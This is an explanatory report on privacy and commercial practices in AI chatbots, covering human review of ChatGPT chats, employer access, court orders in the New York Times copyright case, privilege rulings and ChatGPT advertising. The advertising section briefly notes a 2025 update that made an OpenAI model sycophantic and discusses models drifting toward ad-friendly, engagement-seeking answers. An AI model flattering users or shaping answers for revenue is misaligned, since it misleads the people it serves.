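404 Media asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. OpenAI did not answer before publication but later pointed to a help page. One person who worked with the prompts told 404 Media that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

OpenAI had disclosed human review of conversations, but not where most people would see it. King and colleagues had found in 2025 that both Google's and OpenAI's policies covered human review for training. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page on how it uses conversations to improve its models contained nothing about human readers. The company lists them on a separate page about consumer data.

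Google puts its warning in Gemini itself: "Don't enter confidential information or any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see." OpenAI gives similar advice, but on a help page that users have to find. Christakis studied five assistants and found that Gemini's warning was the most prominent. The warning helps users decide what to type, but it doesn't help those who have already entered such information or who need help with a problem they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

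In Europe, where OpenAI puts the notice could matter legally. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, in which the EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that a data controller must inform people when it collects their data, before it passes the data to anyone. This duty applies if the controller can identify the person, even if the recipient cannot. OpenAI would therefore still have to tell users about its contractors even if it hid usernames from them. A dispute would more likely be about whether a privacy policy and a help page had told users clearly enough.

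### What an employer can see

When an employee moves from a personal account to a company workspace, their conversations are no longer among those that OpenAI's contractors read for training, but their employer may gain access to them. Under OpenAI's notice *Data access for your managed ChatGPT account*, an administrator may be able to read, export, audit, keep and delete an employee's prompts, files and responses, depending on the workspace's configuration and the law. The notice covers Enterprise, Business, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers accounts.

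OpenAI offers Enterprise and Edu customers a tool called the Compliance Platform. It connects workspace records, including conversations, uploaded files and memories, to the software that companies use to search documents for lawsuits, detect leaks and monitor security. In an Enterprise workspace, only an owner can create the credentials for the most sensitive access, so an ordinary administrator can't simply browse colleagues' chats.

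For eligible Enterprise customers, temporary chats remain available through the compliance tool for 30 days, even if the workspace has a different retention period. If an employee uses one to ask about a medical condition or a rival job offer, the chat does not appear in their own history, but their employer may still be able to read it.

It is less clear who can read conversations in ChatGPT Business. OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business* says that members cannot automatically see one another's chats, that usage analytics do not reveal transcripts, and that data export is not available. Someone reading only that page might conclude that employers cannot read their employees' chats.

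However, OpenAI's broader privacy terms now let administrators view, export and delete users' conversations and decide how long the workspace keeps its data, according to a change ConductAtlas recorded on 28 May 2026. Under the old wording, only end users could view their conversations, and each user controlled whether to keep them. The old text on retention resembles what OpenAI had published for ChatGPT Team, so the change probably applied to Business.

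These statements may be compatible, since analytics could hide transcripts while a workspace owner can get them another way. OpenAI tells Business users who want an export to ask the workspace owner. Employees are safer assuming that their employer can read their chats.

Employers have legitimate reasons to want access to their staff's AI conversations. A bank may have to keep records of staff communications, and a company investigating a leak needs to know what information got out. But this access leaves employees with less control in some respects than free users, who can download their data or delete their accounts without asking anyone.

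### The gap between expectation and practice

In the IAPP article, Christakis, who holds a chair in the legal implications of AI at the University of Grenoble Alpes, summarises his study *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* The study compares the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It covers only consumer use, and only what providers do with conversations. A second part will cover courts, governments and hackers.

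His most important finding here is that every provider reserves the ability to have people read consumer conversations, whether for safety, quality, enforcement or support. He describes the result as opacity, not widespread abuse. All five providers promise in some form not to sell users' data, but users can't learn from that promise which suppliers can see it. Providers may still share chats with cloud companies, review contractors, safety vendors and customer-support systems. Contracts usually restrict what those suppliers can do, and some of the sharing protects users.

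A memory profile can reveal more to a reader than a single chat, because it can combine details such as illnesses and quarrels from months of conversations. For example, Project Lily's contractors saw summaries that gave them some knowledge of a user's other conversations while they reviewed one.

Christakis admits that there is little evidence about what users expect. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% said that chatbot companies should never store health information. A British study found that 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Together, these findings suggest that many people would object if they knew the rules, although people often object to data collection in surveys but accept it in practice.

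He also asked all five chatbots whether an unpublished academic idea could leak to other users. Each called the risk very low or extremely low, then recommended precautions such as replacing the idea's name with "Concept X". These answers are weak evidence, since a chatbot has no special information about how its provider handles data.

As a remedy, he proposes "Sealed Mode", a separate part of the assistant for sensitive subjects, starting with health and mental wellbeing. The provider would not train on these conversations, show advertisements beside them or use them to target advertisements elsewhere. It would delete them quickly by default and keep any memories separate from the rest of the account. Staff could read a conversation only in defined exceptional cases, and the provider would keep an auditable record of each access.

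Sealed Mode would do more than a temporary chat, which mainly keeps a conversation out of the user's history and out of training. It would also let a patient return to the same subject over several months, which isn't possible with a temporary chat because it isn't saved. Business tiers already offer several of these protections, including excluding customers from training and advertising by default, so part of the proposal is to give individuals what organisations already get.

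Christakis argues that the technology exists to process AI requests on servers designed to be unable to keep the data afterwards. He cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute and a similar system that Meta built for WhatsApp. These examples show that a provider can enforce some limits through engineering instead of asking users to trust it. Running the largest models this way, with memory and safety checks, would be harder.

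The exceptions are probably the difficult part. Some people who discuss their mental health are in danger, and a provider that could never read conversations would find it harder to notice them or to learn from failures. Christakis allows narrow safety exceptions, defined in advance. But if a classifier could trigger them whenever someone mentioned self-harm, people could again read many of the most sensitive conversations. Christakis also recommends telling users, where feasible, when a conversation goes to a human reviewer, which would at least let them see how often the exceptions apply.

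### One letter in four accounts

Suppose the manager of a small firm wants help wording a letter that lists twelve employees and their new salaries. She pastes it into an OpenAI service without changing the privacy settings.

| Account | Who may read the letter, and why | How long OpenAI may keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Free | OpenAI's staff and contractors, for abuse or security investigations, support, legal matters and model improvement | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days; a de-identified copy may last longer |
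| Personal subscription | The same people, for the same reasons | The same |
| ChatGPT Business | OpenAI's staff, for support, abuse investigations and legal matters; contractors in some cases; probably the firm's administrator | Until she deletes it, then up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| API with ZDR | Nobody at OpenAI, apart from stated exceptions; anyone with access to the firm's own logs | Not after answering, apart from stated exceptions |

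If she uses the free account or the subscription, a contractor who rates ChatGPT's writing could read the letter. The contractor would not see her username, but that does little to protect the twelve people named in the letter. Privacy Filter should remove their names, but it might leave someone's salary next to a job title that no one else at the firm holds. Turning off training beforehand would prevent this kind of review, unless she later rated the response. Staff could still read the letter for the other three reasons.

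The firm also cannot search her personal account or delete anything from it, so the letter stays in her chat history if she leaves for a competitor.

The Business workspace solves that problem and keeps the letter from being used to improve models. However, the administrator may be a colleague whose own salary is in the letter, or who should not know everyone else's. A colleague who reads this letter could do more harm than a stranger abroad. On Enterprise, the firm could limit the most sensitive access to the workspace's owner and have chats deleted after 90 days.

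ZDR leaves the least data with OpenAI, but the manager would need software that connects to the API, and OpenAI would have to approve the firm. ZDR also covers only OpenAI's copy. If the firm's software logs every request for debugging, the salaries will stay in that log until someone at the firm deletes them.

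## Can a court obtain a conversation, and does the tier matter?

American courts can order an AI provider to keep conversations it would otherwise delete and to hand over conversations as evidence. Judges in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to do both, although the orders did not cover every tier. Courts have also begun to decide whether people who discuss their legal troubles with a chatbot can withhold those conversations from a prosecutor or opposing party.

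### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for training AI models on its articles, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers also alleged that people were using ChatGPT to get copies of articles without paying. That made users' conversations possible evidence, including those that users had deleted and OpenAI would soon erase.

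In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the erasure. The magistrate judge refused to order OpenAI to keep everything, but asked whether it could set deleted chats aside or anonymise them. She did not get a clear answer. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). The order applied even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

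Three days later, Wang refused to reconsider. She repeated her worry from January that someone who had found a way to read the Times through ChatGPT might hear about the lawsuit and delete their chats. A sample of the remaining chats would then miss the most important evidence.

OpenAI objected that this was speculation. In its brief of 3 June, OpenAI (2025) argued that it already had tens of billions of conversations to sample from, and that the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the extra data would be irrelevant. Its argument was strongest for the API, though Wang still kept the API under the order. API customers could not delete individual logs, which all expired after 30 days, so they could not have deleted selected logs to hide what they had done.

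Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reported that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order on 26 June. He considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright. The publishers had little evidence for this, but testing it required comparing deleted chats with retained ones, and OpenAI was erasing the deleted ones.

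The people whose chats were at stake had almost no say. At least one outsider asked to join the case to object, but the court refused on procedural grounds.

### Which tiers the order covered

The second column of this table comes from OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). The third column concerns a later order and comes from Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

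| Tier | Did OpenAI have to keep deleted data? | Did the 20 million chats given to the publishers include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Plus, Pro | Yes | Yes |
| Team (now Business) | Yes | No |
| API | Yes | No |
| API with zero data retention (ZDR) | No | No |
| Enterprise, Edu | No | No |

OpenAI says the order excluded ZDR data because it never stored that data and so had nothing to preserve. It also says the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order excluded Enterprise, but it doesn't say why Enterprise or Edu was excluded. One possible reason is that the publishers had complained about deletions from Free, Plus and Pro accounts, though that would not explain why the order covered the API.

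The order therefore covered Pro subscribers as well as free users, and it covered small firms on Team and developers using the API even though they had commercial contracts. In its brief, OpenAI called its commitments to API customers "ironclad", but its published retention policy had always made an exception for legal requirements. The order also affected developers who had relied on the 30-day limit when making promises to their own customers.

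The duty to keep newly deleted data ended on 26 September 2025, under the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to store the data it had already preserved, except for data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Wherever requests came from, it also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to web domains the publishers had identified, many of them small news sites.

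In October 2025 OpenAI said the stored data dated from April to September, and only a small, audited legal and security team could access it. So an American who deleted a chat about their divorce in June 2025 could not assume it was gone by the end of the year.

### The 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read conversations, and in November 2025 OpenAI was fighting an order to give them 20 million chats, drawn at random from December 2022 to November 2024, after removing information that identified the users. The dates show that the sample came from conversations OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, not from the deleted chats it had set aside in 2025. Chats that users had deleted early enough were therefore presumably not included.

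OpenAI proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. Wang rejected this, and Stein affirmed her decision on 5 January 2026. According to Ars Technica's *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, Stein agreed that chats containing no copied articles could still be relevant to OpenAI's defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. For example, they might help show whether people use ChatGPT instead of a newspaper. Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the same chats to the plaintiffs in a related class action, as OpenAI noted in a December 2025 brief.

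Removing identifiers only partly protects users, as the Project Lily leak showed. Stein still rejected the argument that handing over the chats would invade users' privacy, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

On 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as anonymous and recently discovered. They predate a filter that OpenAI introduced to stop its models from reproducing books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). They are therefore more likely than later chats to contain the copying that the publishers are looking for.

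In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They said it had misrepresented its ability to search its training data and chat logs. They also accused it of deleting billions of potentially relevant conversations or making them unsearchable, according to the CADE Project's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*. OpenAI has denied under oath that it deleted data in response to the litigation.

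OpenAI argues that the chats support its side. In a brief of 23 October, it said its expert had found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one for every 830,000 chats. If the figure is right, the court exposed many people's conversations to find very little verbatim copying. However, the publishers could not have known this beforehand, and they wanted the other chats for different reasons. In early November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide parts of the case without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

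### Privilege and work product

The copyright case concerned chats by people outside the lawsuit. When people are in legal trouble themselves, their opponent may demand what they told a chatbot about their case. Two rules of American law might let them refuse.

Attorney-client privilege protects communications between a client and a lawyer if their purpose is to get or give legal advice and the client intends them to be confidential and keeps them so. The client can normally refuse to reveal these communications, however useful they would be as evidence, so courts interpret the privilege narrowly.

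Work-product protection covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit or trial, such as a lawyer's notes on which witnesses to call. Its main purpose is to let lawyers plan a case without the other side seeing their preparation. The protection is weaker than privilege, because an opponent with a strong enough need can sometimes obtain the material. Courts disagree about how far it covers work that people do without a lawyer.

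### United States v. Heppner

Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. He entered information from his lawyers and later shared the results with them, but they had not asked him to use Claude. When FBI agents arrested him in November and searched his home, they found about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

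In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) let the prosecutors read the documents. He ruled on 10 February and gave his written reasons a week later. He believed no American court had addressed the question before.

Rakoff denied privilege mainly because Claude is not a lawyer, which he considered enough to defeat the claim. He also found that Heppner could not have expected confidentiality. He wrote that Anthropic told users in its consumer privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including government regulators, without a subpoena. Finally, he found that Heppner had not sought legal advice from Claude, though he thought this was a closer question.

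Rakoff described the training too broadly, because Anthropic did not yet train on consumer chats by default under the February 2025 policy he cited. But his conclusion did not depend on training, because the policy also warned that Anthropic might disclose personal data in connection with disputes and litigation.

Rakoff also cited Stein's January ruling for the view that users lack substantial privacy interests in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a public AI platform and that the platform keeps in the normal course of business. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a service that doesn't keep conversations.

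The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and because the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them. Rakoff also found that Heppner had waived any privilege over the information from his lawyers by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic.

### A ruling that went the other way

On the day of Rakoff's oral decision, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite conclusion in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner*. *Warner* was a civil case, and the person who had used ChatGPT was representing herself.

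That difference may explain much of the conflict. In civil cases, the federal work-product rule covers material that either a party or their lawyer prepares. A person without a lawyer has to do the legal planning themselves, so a rule that covered only lawyers' thinking would not protect them. Rakoff took a narrower view, declining to follow an earlier decision from his own district.

The two rulings also reflect a disagreement about whether a chatbot is a tool or something closer to a person. Organising one's thoughts with a tool, such as a word processor, doesn't obviously disclose them to anyone, but doing so with something closer to a person looks like telling a stranger. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* treats the chatbot as closer to a person and defends Rakoff's ruling on privilege. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After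 United States v. Heppner*, call his ruling flawed and argue that it threatens the access to legal services that AI can provide.

### Would a business tier or a lawyer's request have helped?

Rakoff did not discuss business tiers. A contract that treats prompts as confidential, as OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement did, would have given Heppner a better argument on confidentiality. But Claude still would not have been a lawyer, so on Rakoff's reasoning Heppner would probably have lost with an Enterprise account too.

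A lawyer's request might have mattered more. Privilege can extend to people who help a lawyer advise a client, such as an accountant who explains the client's finances. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like one of these helpers. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* treats this as an invitation to lawyers, but Rakoff's wording is cautious and he did not have to decide the point. The conversation would still have to be confidential, and a business tier could make the difference there.

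Both rulings come from trial courts, so other judges are free to disagree with them. In April 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) listed several questions that *Heppner* left open, including whether a non-public AI tool or another provider's privacy policy would change the result, and whether a lawyer's own use of AI to prepare a case is protected.

### A promise of confidentiality and the absence of data

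A confidentiality clause limits what a provider may do by choice, but it does not override a valid subpoena (a legal demand for evidence), whether the customer is a bank or a free user. A large customer may have negotiated a right to advance notice, which would give its lawyers time to object. If the objection fails, the provider has to hand over what it has.

A provider cannot hand over data that no longer exists, so completed deletion protects a conversation in a way that a contract cannot. If a provider promises to delete data within 30 days, a court can still intervene before then, as happened to OpenAI's users. ZDR leaves much less data to obtain, although a court can still reach anything the provider keeps under its exceptions. The copyright case did not test whether a court could order a provider to start recording ZDR traffic.

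Customers who expect to be sued can't safely start deleting conversations, because American courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep. Deleting the provider's copy may not help anyway. The FBI found Heppner's documents in his home, so prosecutors would have had them even if Anthropic had stored nothing.

Similarly, a company that keeps its staff's Enterprise chats for years may have to produce them in its own lawsuits, and its compliance software makes them easy to search. The 2025 order did not cover Enterprise customers, but in most disputes an employee who regularly deletes chats from a free account could leave less for an opponent to find.

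## Does paying keep advertising out?

ChatGPT shows ads on its free tier and its $8-a-month Go plan, but not on plans that cost $20 a month or more. Advertising is unusual in depending on how much a consumer pays. OpenAI trains on data from all personal accounts by default, for example, whatever they cost. Anthropic shows no ads on any tier of Claude, including the free one.

### The price of avoiding ads in ChatGPT

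The rules in this table come from OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page.

| Option | US price per month | Ads? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Turning off personalisation does not remove the ads |
| Free with ads turned off | $0 | No | Fewer messages, and no access to some tools, such as image generation or deep research |
| Go | $8 | Yes | No option to turn ads off |
| Plus | $20 | No | None |

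A Go subscriber who wants no ads therefore has to go back to Free or pay another $12 a month for Plus. Temporary chats don't show ads, which helps with a single question.

About 35 million of ChatGPT's 900 million users, or roughly 4%, were paying for Plus or Pro in July 2026, according to a report cited in Digiday's *OpenAI builds offerings on consent as it expands ChatGPT ads to Europe*. Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer quoted in the article, worries that people on the cheaper plans could feel pressured to pay if they don't want OpenAI to use their data for ads.

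OpenAI has expanded the ads quickly. It began showing them to logged-in American adults on 9 February 2026 (OpenAI, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). Ads reached the UK in June and another 31 European countries in late August. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

### How OpenAI chooses an ad

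An advertiser gives OpenAI an ad, the page it links to and a bid, and can add "context hints" that describe the conversations where the ad would be relevant. When a user sends a message, a system separate from the chat model looks for a suitable ad. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that this system uses its own language model to work out from several messages what the user wants and to run the auction. It ranks the ads partly by relevance and partly by bid, and the winner usually appears below the answer with a label.

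The system can choose an ad based on the current conversation alone, or it can also use past conversations and memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, gives the example of someone who asks for help choosing a mattress. If the system uses only the current conversation, it can match ads to that request, the person's rough location and their device, so it might show an ad for any mattress shop that delivers there.

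Suppose the same person had spent the previous month asking ChatGPT how to furnish a tiny flat after losing their job. With personalisation on, the system could use those chats to show an ad for a cheap folding bed instead. That ad may be more useful, but OpenAI would have used a conversation about unemployment to sell furniture.

Advertisers also learn different things from a click under the two methods. When someone clicks on the general mattress ad, the shop learns that they are interested in mattresses, which it would have learned from the visit anyway. The folding-bed company doesn't learn about the lost job, because OpenAI doesn't tell it why a particular person saw the ad. But if an ad goes only to a narrow group, the advertiser can infer that anyone who clicks on it probably belongs to that group. OpenAI says it has guardrails against narrow targeting, so the risk depends on how broad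 it requires the groups to be.

Choosing ads based on the current conversation is not always much more private, because some people keep one chat going for weeks and the whole thread counts as current.

### What advertisers receive

OpenAI promises that advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address or IP address (a number that identifies an internet connection). Advertisers get totals, such as how many people saw an ad or clicked on it.

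This promise covers only what OpenAI sends. If a user clicks an ad, their browser gives the advertiser's website their IP address, as it does with any website, and the user may well enter a name and email address to buy something.

Advertisers can then send information back to OpenAI by putting its "pixel", a small piece of tracking code, on their websites, or by reporting sales through a separate connection between the two companies' systems. OpenAI was due to make these pixels match customers automatically by default in August 2026, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT Free and Go users in Europe face ads* (2026). The pixel hashes details that a customer enters in a form, such as an email address, turning them into a code. The same address always produces the same code, so OpenAI can match the customer to an account without receiving the readable address.

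OpenAI has said in its US privacy policy since 30 April that it may receive information about users' purchases from advertisers (quoted in PPC Land's *OpenAI's privacy policy now lets advertisers send purchase data*). OpenAI could therefore know, for example, both what someone asked about mattresses and which mattress they bought. OpenAI's *Ad tools terms* also let an advertiser upload a list of its customers and ask OpenAI to show them ads.

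OpenAI also advertises its own products on other companies' sites, for example by showing free users an ad for Pro. To do this, it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners. According to the news site The Keyword, marketing cookies are on by default for free users in the US, who can opt out, while Plus and Enterprise customers are exempt. Paying for Plus therefore removes some tracking outside ChatGPT as well as the ads inside it.

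### Where personalisation needs consent

Reports disagree about whether OpenAI uses past chats to choose ads, mostly because the answer depends on the country.

| Where | Ads began | Can past chats and memory influence ads? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | February 2026 | Yes, unless the user turns this off |
| UK | June 2026 | Only if the user consents |
| European Economic Area and Switzerland | August 2026 | Not at first; later, only if the user consents |

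Christakis describes the American default and adds that the system draws on stored memories only if the user has memory turned on. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers the UK, sets out the European rule. Elsewhere, OpenAI says only that the use of past chats depends on the country and the user's settings. Its help page presents personalisation as a setting users can turn off, with an exception only for the European Economic Area and Switzerland, so the American default probably applies in many other places.

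Pogorelec's article, for example, reports that memories from earlier chats don't affect ads yet. Its wording closely follows the notice that OpenAI sent to European users on 15 August, but the article doesn't name a country, so an American reader would wrongly think the statement applies in the United States.

The date the consent rule took effect in the UK is less clear. Digiday quotes the consent clause in *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* and reports that OpenAI added it on 2 June, just before British users saw their first ads. But PPC Land checked a version of the European policy dated 4 June and found no mention of advertising. The clause is in the version dated 24 August.

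Europeans who refuse consent still see ads, which OpenAI bases on the current conversation, location, time of day and type of device. It relies on legitimate interest instead of consent to use this data. To avoid ads entirely, Europeans, like Americans, can either pay or accept a more limited free service. This choice raises a separate question about European rules on paying to avoid tracking.

### Children and sensitive subjects

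OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it identifies as belonging to someone under 18. It uses the age on the account and a model that predicts age from signals such as the times of day a person uses ChatGPT and the topics they discuss. Protecting minors from advertising this way involves analysing users' behaviour, and the model will sometimes mistake a teenager for an adult.

People who use ChatGPT without signing in are harder to protect because they have no account for OpenAI to check. The February test excluded them, but OpenAI now shows them ads that it considers suitable for all ages. A 14-year-old who doesn't sign in could therefore see ads, though not ones for adult products.

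Ads are also not supposed to appear near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes checks meant to keep them out of conversations where the user is emotionally vulnerable, too. The hard cases are conversations that start with shopping. Someone may want a new mattress because their back hurts, or because they haven't slept properly since a death in the family, and the system has to detect when the subject has changed.

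The rule is about where ads appear. OpenAI doesn't promise on its help page that a health conversation won't influence an ad in a later chat about something else. American users worried about this can turn off the use of past chats and memory, or use a temporary chat.

### Meta, Google and Anthropic

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used conversations with its assistant to choose the ads and posts that people see on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health or politics for ads, but people who used the assistant could not opt out. The change did not initially apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Meta sold ad-free subscriptions to Facebook and Instagram in the EU and the UK but not in the United States, so Americans could not pay to stop their chats from influencing their ads.

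Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in early 2026 that there were "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini, as Christakis reports. That is a statement of intent, and plans can change. Google already sold ads beside AI-written summaries in its search engine.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it said in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of ads, sponsored links and product placements that users hadn't asked for. The statement makes no exception for free users, so they are promised more protection from ads than OpenAI's paying Go subscribers. However, this is a policy, not a contract, and Anthropic says it would explain its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision.

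### Do ads change the answers?

OpenAI says advertisers can't shape or rank ChatGPT's responses. It also says the chat model has no access to ads by default, so a user who wants to discuss an ad has to share it with ChatGPT first. If this description is accurate, a company can't pay to have ChatGPT recommend its product.

Anthropic's worry is mostly about incentives. In its example, a user mentions having trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would explore possible causes, such as stress, habits and the bedroom. One that depends on ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads shown separately from the assistant's answers would reward a company for keeping people in the chat longer, although the most helpful conversation may be short.

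Advertising could influence a model's answers even if advertisers have no direct say in them. A company could train its model on signals that rise with ad revenue, such as how often people return, and the model could drift towards longer or more shopping-related answers. OpenAI promises that it does not optimise for time spent and puts trust ahead of revenue. But its models can change in ways it doesn't intend, as when an update in 2025 made one sycophantic.

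There is little public evidence that OpenAI has avoided this. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. In August it said its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience remained strong. It gave no figures either time, and trust would be a poor test if users couldn't tell that the answers had changed.

An experiment from before ChatGPT had ads suggests that users often can't tell when a chatbot's answers contain advertising. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product ads into its answers. They divided 179 people between versions with no ads, labelled ads and unlabelled ads. Participants struggled to notice the ads, and rated the answers with unlabelled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. The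 study was fairly small and tested a practice that OpenAI says it doesn't use, but it is a good reason not to treat users' satisfaction as evidence that answers are free of commercial influence.

A better test would ask ChatGPT's free tier the same questions many times, with ads on and with ads off, and compare how often it recommended products. That could detect whether ads directly affect answers. It would miss a change made in training, because both versions could be using the same altered model. Paying for Plus might not avoid such a change either, since subscribers would still be using models from a company that sells ads.

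### Do ads encourage people to disclose more?

A detailed conversation is more valuable to advertisers than a few search terms, and OpenAI sells ads on that basis. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI tells marketers that people explain their goals, priorities and constraints to ChatGPT. This gives the company a reason to make ChatGPT draw people out by asking more questions, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has done so. Visible ads could also lead people to share less, by reminding them that they are talking to a business.

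Sponsored Agents create the clearest new opportunity for people to disclose information to advertisers. OpenAI began testing them in September 2026, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. Clicking an ad opens a conversation with an AI agent that a business has sponsored. OpenAI says that advertisers see any messages people send them directly through an ad. Someone who has just told ChatGPT about their sleep and budget might easily tell a mattress company's agent the same things without noticing that the company can now see them.

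Sponsored Agents also give some support to Anthropic's prediction that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on it. Within eight months, OpenAI went from ads below answers for logged-in Americans to ads during image generation, ads for logged-out users, and conversations with advertisers' agents. It has kept its promises to label ads and not to show them in Plus.

### The case for ads

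OpenAI's main argument is that ads pay for free and cheap access to better AI. Under its conditions for turning ads off, someone who can't afford a subscription gets more messages and tools with ads than without them, and can decide whether the exchange is worth it. If OpenAI dropped ads and cut the free tier to save money, many of the people who lost access would be those least able to pay.

So far, ChatGPT's ads have brought in little money per user. On 31 August 2026, OpenAI said its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, while more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. That is less than $1 per user per year, compared with $96 from a Go subscriber, although OpenAI had only just started showing ads in many countries.

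OpenAI expects far more, and Digiday reported in June that the company projected $102 billion in advertising revenue in 2030. With today's 1.2 billion weekly users, that would be $85 per user, nearly as much as a year's Go subscription. That revenue could pay for a much better free service, but it would also make it much harder for OpenAI to turn down a change that made answers slightly worse and ads more profitable.

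A company can offer free access to AI without ads. Anthropic, for example, funds Claude's free tier from business contracts and subscriptions. It acknowledges that going without ads has tradeoffs and that other companies might reasonably decide differently. It also has to keep the cost of the free tier down, which it does partly by investing in smaller models.

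## Do free users get a different model, and is it less safe?

ChatGPT's free tier and its $8 Go plan run on a smaller model than the plans that cost $20 a month or more. In OpenAI's own tests, the smaller model makes more factual errors. It responds to people in crisis about as well as the larger one, and it is easier to misuse on some subjects but not others.

### Which model answers on each tier

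In OpenAI's GPT-6 family, Astra is the most capable model, Sol is cheaper, and Luna is the fastest and cheapest. The table covers ordinary chats in December 2026 and comes from OpenAI's help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

| Plan | Quick answers | Harder questions | At a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, Go | Luna | Luna with more time to think | Ordinary text has no limit; tools have separate ones |
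| Plus | Sol | Sol, at two higher levels of thinking | Another available model may take over |
| Pro | Sol | Sol, at three higher levels, or GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra | On the $200 plan, an older model replaces GPT-6 Pro |
| Business, Enterprise | Sol | The same as Pro, unless an administrator restricts it | Depends on the workspace |

Go subscribers are grouped with free users here, as they are with ads. Price matters more than the type of contract, although a $20 Business seat, unlike a $20 Plus subscription, includes some use of GPT-6 Pro.

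OpenAI has published conflicting information about which version of Luna free users have. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 October list GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go users from the next day, and *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported the same plan. But the help page above and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna in December. OpenAI may not have updated these pages, or it may not have finished the rollout. Paying users have meanwhile moved again, to a version of GPT-6.2 Sol tuned for everyday conversation (Europa Press' *OpenAI lanza una versión de GPT-6.2 Sol optimizada para conversaciones cotidianas* (2026)).

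OpenAI charges a twentieth as much for GPT-6 Luna as for GPT-6 Sol. A request that costs 4.5 cents on Astra would cost 0.9 cents on Sol and less than 0.05 cents on Luna. Luna's low price makes unlimited free chats much easier to afford.

ChatGPT's free service has improved, but it doesn't include OpenAI's best models. When GPT-5.6 came out in July, free users stayed on an older model in ordinary chats, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). In August they got GPT-5.6 Luna and unlimited text. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* objected that they no longer had any access to OpenAI's best reasoning models. OpenAI replied that Luna was better than the model it replaced, GPT-5.5 Instant.

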